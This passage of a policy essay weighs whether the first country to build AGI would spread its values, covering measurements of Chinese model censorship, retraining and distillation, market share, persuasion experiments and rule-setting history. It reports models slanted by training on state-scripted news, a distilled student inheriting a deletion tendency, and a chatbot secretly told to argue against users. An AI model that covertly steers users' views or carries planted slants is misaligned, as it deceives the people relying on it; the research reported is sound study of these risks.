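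Pan and Xu come closer to separating the effects of regulation from those of training text. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models, so training text can't be the whole explanation. Weaker technology can't be the whole explanation either, because the Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. The study is observational, but its results are about what one would expect if regulation were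 the main cause.

Models gave false answers as well as refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The rates were still fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.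 CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since it belongs to a department whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that American AI "dominates". Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 contain no political results.

*Model Audit*, from the team behind the Nature study of state media, put 828 political prompts to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. This suggests that Chinese state media has some influence on American models, mostly in Chinese, while Chinese developers can slant their models in every language.

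Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all of them, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all of them. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko takes as a sign that China is deliberately aiming propaganda at foreigners. This evidence is weak, because there were only ten questions and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring himself. He also asked the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which Ozerov found to produce slightly less pro-China answers than the simplified characters used on the mainland. A model had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a balanced answer could fail.

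### What the tests miss

DeepSeek's results vary widely from test to test. Pan and Xu found that it refused about 36 percent of their questions in Chinese, while according to the article that IANS summarized, its R1 model refused or deflected about 85 percent of prompts on sensitive topics. These tests used different questions and different definitions of censorship. Results from deliberately provocative questions are also weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will come across Chinese politics.

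The form of the question also matters. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. When he ran Chinese models as coding agents, they usually refused less and leaned less towards China. But political language can also turn up in work that has little to do with politics, where a test that only asks whether Taiwan is a country would miss it. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

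Testers also have to decide what an unbiased answer would be, and a tester in Beijing would decide differently from one in Germany. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". The German company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics and judged between 17 and 41 percent of their answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

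Comparisons by country can also hide large differences between models from the same country. When Ozerov asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and referred to extensive documentation. Buyl and colleagues found that American models disagreed significantly over progressive values, and that Chinese models for the home market differed from those for foreign users. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models for help with 50 factual claims critical of China, to check whether low compliance reflected caution or censorship. Ten of the models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 helped with the claims about China 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for harmless claims.

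Adopters who test a model only on questions about China, such as those about Taiwan, can underestimate the influence of Chinese rules. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four.

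Most of this research is about whether Chinese models repeat Chinese propaganda. There is much less evidence that American models spread democratic values. The Western models in Buyl and colleagues' study described supporters of human rights more favourably, but that is weak evidence that such models make a country more democratic.

### Retraining an open-weight model

An adopter with a model's parameters can continue training it on new text or new examples of good answers. Waight and colleagues measured how far this could move an American model towards the Chinese government's views. They took Meta's Llama 2, whose training data included little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on news scripted by the Chinese state, on other state-controlled news and on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each copy standard English-language training in answering questions and compared its answers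 to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese. The original model called China an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web text still called it an autocracy. A government could easily collect that many articles. The model was small and is now old, and the effect was strongest in Chinese, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems. But if an American company released AGI with open weights, its values would be at least as vulnerable to this kind of retraining, unless the company had found a way to prevent it.

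Retraining Chinese models away from Beijing's positions has had mixed results. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original model's lean "can still creep out". Lingua Sinica reports that a version of DeepSeek retrained outside China could still give problematic answers on some topics that are obvious red lines for Beijing. It may be easier to push a model towards one government's position than to find and remove every trace of another's.

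Another option is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT trained a student on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT tested both models with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The teacher's answers included the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the student's described how the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

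The headline overstates this result. CTGT distilled DeepSeek into an open-weight OpenAI model and didn't remove anything from DeepSeek's own parameters. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's own account, reports that the resulting model's answers stayed the same as those of the original OpenAI model. The experiment therefore shows that a company can learn from a Chinese model's reasoning without taking on its politics, at least for this pair of models. The result may differ when the base model is Chinese. Earlier research cited in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found a much higher rate of censorship in versions of DeepSeek R1 built on Qwen.

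Other traits do pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher had a strong tendency to delete things. A student of the same size chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent without the teacher's influence. Results ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across repeated training runs, so developers can't easily predict what a student will inherit and have to test for it, which they can do only for traits they have thought of.

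### Renting access

A customer who rents access to a model on the provider's servers has far fewer options. The customer can write instructions, give the model trusted documents to draw on and filter its answers. For instance, a Taiwanese ministry could use these methods to stop a rented model from calling Taiwan a province of China. Some providers also offer limited retraining, but they decide what it may change and do not hand over the model's parameters.

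The provider can also change the model while people are using it. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to its software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. A provider that wanted to please the Chinese or US government could change how its model described Taiwan in thousands of products on the same day. The provider can't change copies of an open-weight model that are already on other people's computers.

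The first builder would control the values in its AI while others rented it, but it could lose that control as soon as they had a good alternative. China currently gives up even this control over many of its models by publishing their parameters, which lets others retrain them. Qwen models were the basis for 39 percent of the retrained models that developers created on the sharing platform Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to *Guided Intelligence*.

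Most adopters will probably keep most of the values that the builder gave the model, because finding and changing them takes work and few customers who use a model for accounting care how it answers questions about Taiwan. The builder would therefore have the most influence on questions that adopters never think to check. A dictator who adopted an American AGI would certainly check what it said about him, for example, so the builder would have the least influence on the disputes that matter most to adopters' governments.

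## Whose models the world uses and how far they move opinion

A model's political values can influence other countries only if people there use the model and using it changes what they think or do. So far, capability and popularity have not always gone together, although advocates of racing tend to assume that the first country to build AGI would also become the world's main supplier of AI. The United States has the most capable AI, but Chinese companies have become the largest suppliers of open-weight models, and the United States is not among the twenty countries where people use AI most.

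Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore, but only 33.0 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st. Microsoft had already concluded in *Global AI Adoption 2025* that leading in AI development does not by itself lead to wide use. These estimates count anyone who uses AI, whoever made it, so they don't show which country's models people prefer.

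### American websites and Chinese downloads

Most visits to chatbot websites go to American services. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, counted visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese services. They found that by August 2025 these services received nearly 8.2 billion visits a month, about 93 percent of them to American ones. Ermut, in *LLM Market Share*, found that American services had 90 to 95 percent of visits in all four months of a later comparison.

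Market shares in some countries differ greatly from the worldwide average. Microsoft estimated in its 2025 report that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. American companies restrict or don't offer their services in these countries, so Chinese models face less competition there, and the people whom advocates of democratic AI would most like to reach often can't easily use it.

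Website visits also leave out organizations that download an open-weight model and run it themselves, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes. Hugging Face (2026), a site where developers share such models, reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of its downloads over a year, more than any other country's. Zhang Weilan of the state-run Global Times reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's.

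Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, though, because automated software can download the same model repeatedly and one download can serve millions of people. Among models of known size, small ones with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of another Hugging Face report. Small models often do jobs such as searching and tagging documents, where their output has little room for political opinions.

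Another measure is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In one week of February 2026, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 led with about 1.7 trillion tokens, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 997 billion, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ermut found that in November 2025, Chinese models accounted for 51 percent of developer usage by one measure but only about 7 percent of website visits.

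*Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, reports a count of 1,845 models that accounts in South Korea, an American ally, published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers had built 49.3 percent of them on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on South Korean ones. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 percent. The count gives an unused experiment the same weight as the model behind a popular app, but such a large change seems unlikely to be an accident.

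American companies supply most of the chatbots that people knowingly talk to, while Chinese companies supply many of the models that other people use to build products. The chatbots probably matter more for political influence, at least for now, because their users ask them about history, news and politics. That is good for anyone who wants American values to spread, but the American lead is in consumer products, and OpenAI and others won it well before anyone had built AGI.

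### Why people choose a model

Price is the most obvious reason to choose a Chinese model. In a test of software engineering, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). List prices can exaggerate the difference, because a cheaper model may use more tokens to finish the same job. The South Korean study that Ma describes found that Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as top models per token, but about a quarter as much over a full set of tests.

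More capable models still have an advantage when the work is hard enough. On a test of scientific tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. Many companies therefore use both kinds of model, sending difficult work to an expensive one and everything else to a cheap one, as the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn describes in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. If the first AGI were expensive, its builder might win most of the world's scientific and engineering work while cheaper systems still answered schoolchildren's questions about history. A builder that wanted to spread its values would have to make its AI cheap, whether or not it was first.

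Open weights attract customers who want to change a model or keep control of it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese companies improve their models, which then attract more users. American companies are also customers. Microsoft considered putting a retrained version of DeepSeek V4 into its Copilot Cowork product to save money (Liang, 2026, *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount*). People using such a product might never know that a Chinese company had built the underlying model, and Microsoft would decide which of the model's political tendencies to remove.

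A company can also win users in smaller countries by making its model work well in their languages, even if the model isn't the world's best. In 2025, South Korea climbed from 25th to 18th in Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI use, which Microsoft attributed partly to models that had become better at Korean.

Customers also need somewhere to run the model. A small one runs on a laptop, but the largest need a data centre full of advanced chips. A Chinese company that publishes its model's parameters can reach foreign users without supplying the chips, which helps it get around its chip shortage. An American company that wants to keep its AGI secret has to serve every customer from data centres it controls or trusts.

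Distrust can hurt either country's models. Some Western organizations want alternatives to Chinese models, and Hugging Face mentions OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma as attempts to provide them. But many customers distrust any supplier that can raise prices or withdraw a service, including an American one. Developers' interest in a new open model also lasts only about six weeks on average, so a company that leads in downloads has to keep releasing good models to keep its lead.

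All this makes early adoption less valuable than it sounds. AGI might be so much more useful than anything before it that customers would accept high prices and foreign control. Even then, the first builder would need to sell it widely, and a government that regarded AGI as a strategic weapon might prefer not to export it.

### Selling AI to governments

The American government has started to treat adoption abroad as a goal in itself. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and diplomacy. A country that buys a whole package will find it harder to switch suppliers than one that only rents a model, which could make American influence last longer.

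In May 2025, OpenAI announced its own programme, OpenAI for Countries, as a way to spread "democratic AI". It offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI did not make democratic reform a condition of the deal, so the Emirati government can adopt American AI on a large scale without becoming any more democratic. We may learn more about influence on beliefs from Estonia, which agreed with OpenAI in February 2025 to give students in the 10th and 11th grades a version of ChatGPT made for education.

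China offers developing countries cheap infrastructure and free models. Its premier, Li Qiang, said in July 2025 that China was willing to share its AI experience and products, particularly with the Global South. Drexel thinks China's low prices and recent experience of development give it an advantage there. He credits the Trump administration with some progress in spreading American technology, and suggests that the United States work with India, which could compete better on price.

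Drexel also worries about Chinese "smart cities", which come with surveillance built in. When a government buys cameras and software that can track its opponents, they lose freedom even if nobody's opinions change. Surveillance systems could therefore do much more than chatbots to spread authoritarian practices. Democracies have no obvious equivalent to export, because no product can make a government hold fair elections.

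Some countries would rather not depend on either power. South Korea chose five companies and research groups, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive models at home. Three South Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026. Switzerland has a public programme with similar aims. National models can serve local languages better and follow local law. Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models most in the regions that produce them.

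But a national model isn't always independent. Singapore's national AI programme built a 2025 version of its regional model, Sea-Lion, on Alibaba's Qwen. In the count Ma reports, fewer than one in six of the new models were built on South Korea's own models. Governments can remove some of the foreign values from the models they build on, but they have to know what to look for. If many countries do this well enough, the first builder will supply a lot of the world's AI but have little influence over its politics.

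### What one conversation can do

A popular model might still have no effect on what its users believe. The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from experiments in which people agree to talk with it about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with one of ten policies. Each person then chatted, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

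The AI models moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they chose the issues and had time to research them. Extra coaching barely helped them. The debaters caught up only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

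When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

People may also resist persuasion less when they know it comes from an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

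These abilities could give the builder of a widely used model power over public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could decide which positions it would argue for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, show how much that decision matters. They told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories. Several could substantially raise or lower people's belief in them, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them. If the first builder of AGI kept its lead, it could similarly decide whether its models would argue for dictatorship.

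But the most capable model may not be the most persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British study of more than 42,000 people and 19 models, in which larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading American models on more than 19,000 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A country with the second-best AI could catch up in persuasion by training for it, and might be more willing to do so than the leading country.

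Persuasion across borders is at least possible. Before the 2024 American election, Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking with a chatbot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points the other way after talking with a pro-Trump one. The effects were even larger in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But convincing a Polish voter to like a candidate slightly more is very different from convincing someone in China to want elections. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but never more confident. If that holds elsewhere, foreign AI may be better at making people doubt a government than at winning support for an alternative.

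### Assistants with a slant

The first builder's AI would usually show its values in what it mentioned or suggested while helping people write, study and work, rather than by setting out to argue with them. A few experiments come closer to this kind of influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing aid whose suggestions favoured one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it.

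A model can also influence people when nobody has told it to. In Potter and colleagues' *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 American voters discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with American models that hadn't been told to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice assistant that hadn't been told to take a side moved opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, about as much as an assistant that argued for one of the two sides.

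*Hidden Persuaders* complicates the argument that American AI would spread American values, because the models spread a preference for one American party that almost half the country opposes. Foreign users might also pick up some belief in democracy, but the experiment didn't measure that.

All these effects come from short sessions that researchers arranged. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to ordinary use. The experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

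Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large. The authors conclude that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to have one.

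This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a popular model will change its users' views without their noticing. The chatbot had people's attention and was trying to change their minds, which most builders wouldn't dare to attempt. But it could do so only when one particular economic policy came up, and many people rarely talk about economic policy with anyone. A builder's values could show in answers about history, religion, family and law, so users might come across them far more often.

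Real campaigns have also struggled to turn persuasive AI into votes. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending, but Democrats did better than the polls predicted in key races. One campaign sent voters messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7 percent of them replied. An election result is a poor test of any single cause, and most people ignore messages from strangers, whether a person or an AI writes them. People who consult an assistant every day already give it their attention, so the eight-week experiment is more informative.

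Users can also protect themselves if they know what a model is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested conversations about 60 British policies and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on every policy. A simple label had little effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little education about AI also helps people resist persuasion. Governments that distrust a foreign model could warn their citizens about it, and one like China's could block it.

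### How small effects could add up

None of these experiments settles whether a country's AI would change the values of other countries. Most measured opinions on a single policy or candidate, among adults who had grown up with other influences. This argument for racing concerns AI's effect on whole populations over many years, including children who learn much of what they know from AI and officials who ask it for advice.

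The long-run influence of a slanted assistant depends heavily on whether its effects fade completely, which existing data don't settle. Suppose the assistant adds 1 point of influence every eight weeks, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, and only about a seventh of any effect remains after ten months, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the rest keeps fading at the same rate, the total levels off at about 3 points, however long people use the assistant. But if that last seventh never fades, the lasting part alone reaches about 9 points after ten years. Neither estimate accounts for people who tire of the assistant's opinions or pass them on to friends.

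A 3-point shift could decide a close election but would be unlikely to turn a dictatorship into a democracy, or the reverse. A 9-point shift on many questions at once would matter more, especially if it were largest among the young. Social influence could increase either shift, since people whose friends and teachers all use the same assistant also hear its views from them.

A good test would follow students for years. A country introducing AI in its schools could randomly assign districts to different assistants that had all passed the same checks for safety and accuracy. Some districts might get an American model, some a national one and some a Chinese one, while others would get an assistant later. Assigning whole districts would capture what students learned from one another. Researchers would ask students every year about free speech, elections, foreign countries and current policies,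 and keep asking after they left school. They would also have to record how often each subject came up, so that they could tell an assistant that didn't change students' political views from one that students never asked about politics.

The study would need about 39,000 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, even if the students were all independent. Students in the same district tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be several times higher. The study would also have to run in more than one country, because students in Estonia and Vietnam start with different beliefs and live under different governments.

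Influence on officials would be much quicker to test. A ministry could randomly assign its staff different models for drafting advice on the same decisions, such as whether to buy a surveillance system or how to regulate protests. Reviewers who didn't know which model each person had used could then compare the recommendations. A model that changed a few hundred officials' advice might matter more than one that shifted millions of voters' opinions by a point, and public opinion surveys wouldn't detect the change in advice.

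## Whether the leader in a technology writes its rules

The country that built AGI first might influence others by writing the international rules for AI, even if its AI systems changed few minds abroad. A government can get other countries to follow its rules through technical standards, conditions on access to something they want, treaties, and practices that others choose to copy. The histories of atomic energy, the internet and European data protection show how much a technical lead helps with each method.

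### Four ways to set rules for others

Technical standards are shared specifications that let products from different makers work together, or that define what counts as safe. Committees of experts from companies and national standards bodies write many of them. A company with an early product that works can often get its own design adopted before a committee agrees on one. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months. Anthropic had to be early with the protocol, but it didn't need a much better model than its competitors. The protocol has very little political content, though a standard for facial recognition could have a lot more.

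A government with a large market can also require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, even if it lacks advanced technology. Or it can put conditions on something it supplies, such as chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration published rules that would have let most countries buy limited numbers of advanced AI chips, and more if they met American security requirements. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, before most of them had taken effect. Setting conditions on supply depends on a technical lead more than any other way of setting rules does, but here the lead was in chips, and the United States shares it with Taiwanese manufacturers and a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. A country with the only AGI could also put conditions on access to it, until someone else offered an equivalent.

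Treaties bind only the states that agree to them, and a close second can bargain over their terms almost as well as the leader.

Countries and companies also copy practices that seem to work. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy on which safety measures it would adopt as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI, which had the strongest model at the time, published a similar policy three months later. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised in May 2024 to write such policies, and in 2025 California required them of the largest developers. Britain founded an AI safety institute in 2023, and Japan, Singapore and others soon had their own. Anthropic and Britain each had a workable idea when others were looking for one, though neither had the most advanced AI.

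### Atomic energy

The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That monopoly probably gave it as good a chance as any country will get to write the rules for a technology alone.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country from punishment for breaking the rules. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

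Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out the controls. Soviet leaders had good reasons to dislike Baruch's plan. They would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up their own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time, and the Americans would still have known how to build more. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

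Historians disagree about whether the American government expected the Soviet Union to accept its offer. Either way, the United States was asking its rival to accept permanent inferiority in exchange for a promise. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, in which China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for some of its benefits, has much the same problem. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, but President Truman didn't do so.

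American policy during the monopoly was otherwise mostly secrecy. A law of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs and went on to test its own in 1952. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme reversed this policy. The United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out such inspections, opened in 1957. Other countries had a reason to accept American conditions only because the United States was now willing to share its technology. But sharing also helped India make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

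The idea for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, which had no such weapons and no nuclear industry. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, campaigned for one from 1958, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously backed his proposal. It became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union decided they wanted it. The Soviet Union was especially afraid of a West German bomb, and the United States feared a world with dozens of nuclear powers. In 1967, they submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

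The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members give up the right to build any. In return, the others get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. These rules favoured the Soviet Union as much as the United States, and even China, which had tested its first bomb only in 1964 and didn't join until 1992. Drexel argues that later arms control with the Soviet Union suited the United States better, because limits on the number of weapons let it compete more cheaply on quality. A technical lead can improve the terms a country gets, even if it can't make a rival sign.

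### The internet

The internet is a better precedent for people who expect the first builder to write the rules. Two American engineers, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, published the design of its basic protocols in 1974 with funding from the Defense Department, and the department's network switched to them in 1983. During the 1980s, many governments, including the American one, officially preferred a rival set of protocols that international committees were developing. The American design won anyway because it already worked, cost nothing and ran on many universities' computers. It lets any network join without permission and moves data without checking its contents.

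The United States had more direct control over the naming system, which turns a name such as "example.com" into the numerical address of a computer. A single master file at the top of this system, the root zone, lists who runs ".com", ".cn" and every other ending. Whoever controls this file could in principle make most of a country's websites very hard to find. In 1998, the US Commerce Department gave day-to-day management of the system to ICANN, a non-profit in California, but kept the right to approve changes to the root zone.

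China, Brazil and others argued at UN summits in 2003 and 2005 that one government shouldn't oversee the internet's domain name system, and many of them wanted a UN body to take over. The United States refused and kept its role until 2016, when it handed oversight to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, governments and users rather than to the UN. The private management that the United States preferred has continued in the decade since.

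This is a success for the country that came first, but it probably depended on the United States rarely using its power for political ends. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings from the root zone, and ICANN refused because it considers neutrality essential to its work. If it had agreed, Russia, China and others would have had a strong reason to build a separate naming system. A leader that wants to keep control of shared infrastructure may have to avoid using it to promote its values.

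China connected to the internet in 1994 and built a controlled network on the same protocols. Most foreign traffic enters through a small number of gateways run by state-owned companies. Equipment there drops traffic to forbidden addresses, gives false answers when someone looks up a forbidden domain name, and breaks connections in which it detects forbidden content. The government also makes Chinese companies police their own users and blocks many of their foreign competitors. It therefore decides which foreign data reaches people in China, even though American engineers designed the protocols that carry it.

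Drexel thinks the United States could have done more about this. He complains that it relied on statements, such as a UN resolution on human rights online that the Human Rights Council has passed six times, while American companies helped build China's system. It is hard to know whether more pressure would have worked, since the Chinese government cared more about controlling its network than any foreign government cared about opening it.

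### European data protection and AI law

Europe has greatly influenced how the world handles personal data without leading in the technology. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is. Regulators can fine serious offenders up to 4 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Few large companies want to give up a market of about 450 million people.

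Once a company has to follow European rules somewhere, it may find it easier to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers around the world. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would fall outside the European law. The effect is therefore weaker when a company can easily treat customers differently by region, as AI developers often can by changing a model's instructions or filters.

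Governments have also copied the GDPR, partly because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Japan and South Korea brought their rules closer to Europe's before they got this status, and Brazil used the GDPR as a model for its own law. But a government can copy a foreign law without adopting the values that inspired it. China borrowed a lot from the GDPR for a 2021 law, which gives people rights against companies but does little to limit surveillance by the state.

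Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* describes how the EU now wants to set a global benchmark for AI as well. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers foreign developers who sell in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. South Korea has passed an AI law with a similar focus on high-risk uses.

But the EU has become less confident in its own rules. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were supposed to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and changing the GDPR to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Companies had complained about costs, the technical standards they needed weren't ready, and the American government had objected to European regulation of American companies. Many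 European politicians also worried that strict rules would leave Europe even further behind in AI.

A technical lead may matter more for keeping rules in place than for writing them. A country with strong AI companies of its own can regulate with less fear that foreign companies will withhold their best products. If AGI were valuable enough, excluding its builder from the European market would hurt Europe more than the builder.

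### Who is writing AI's rules in late 2026

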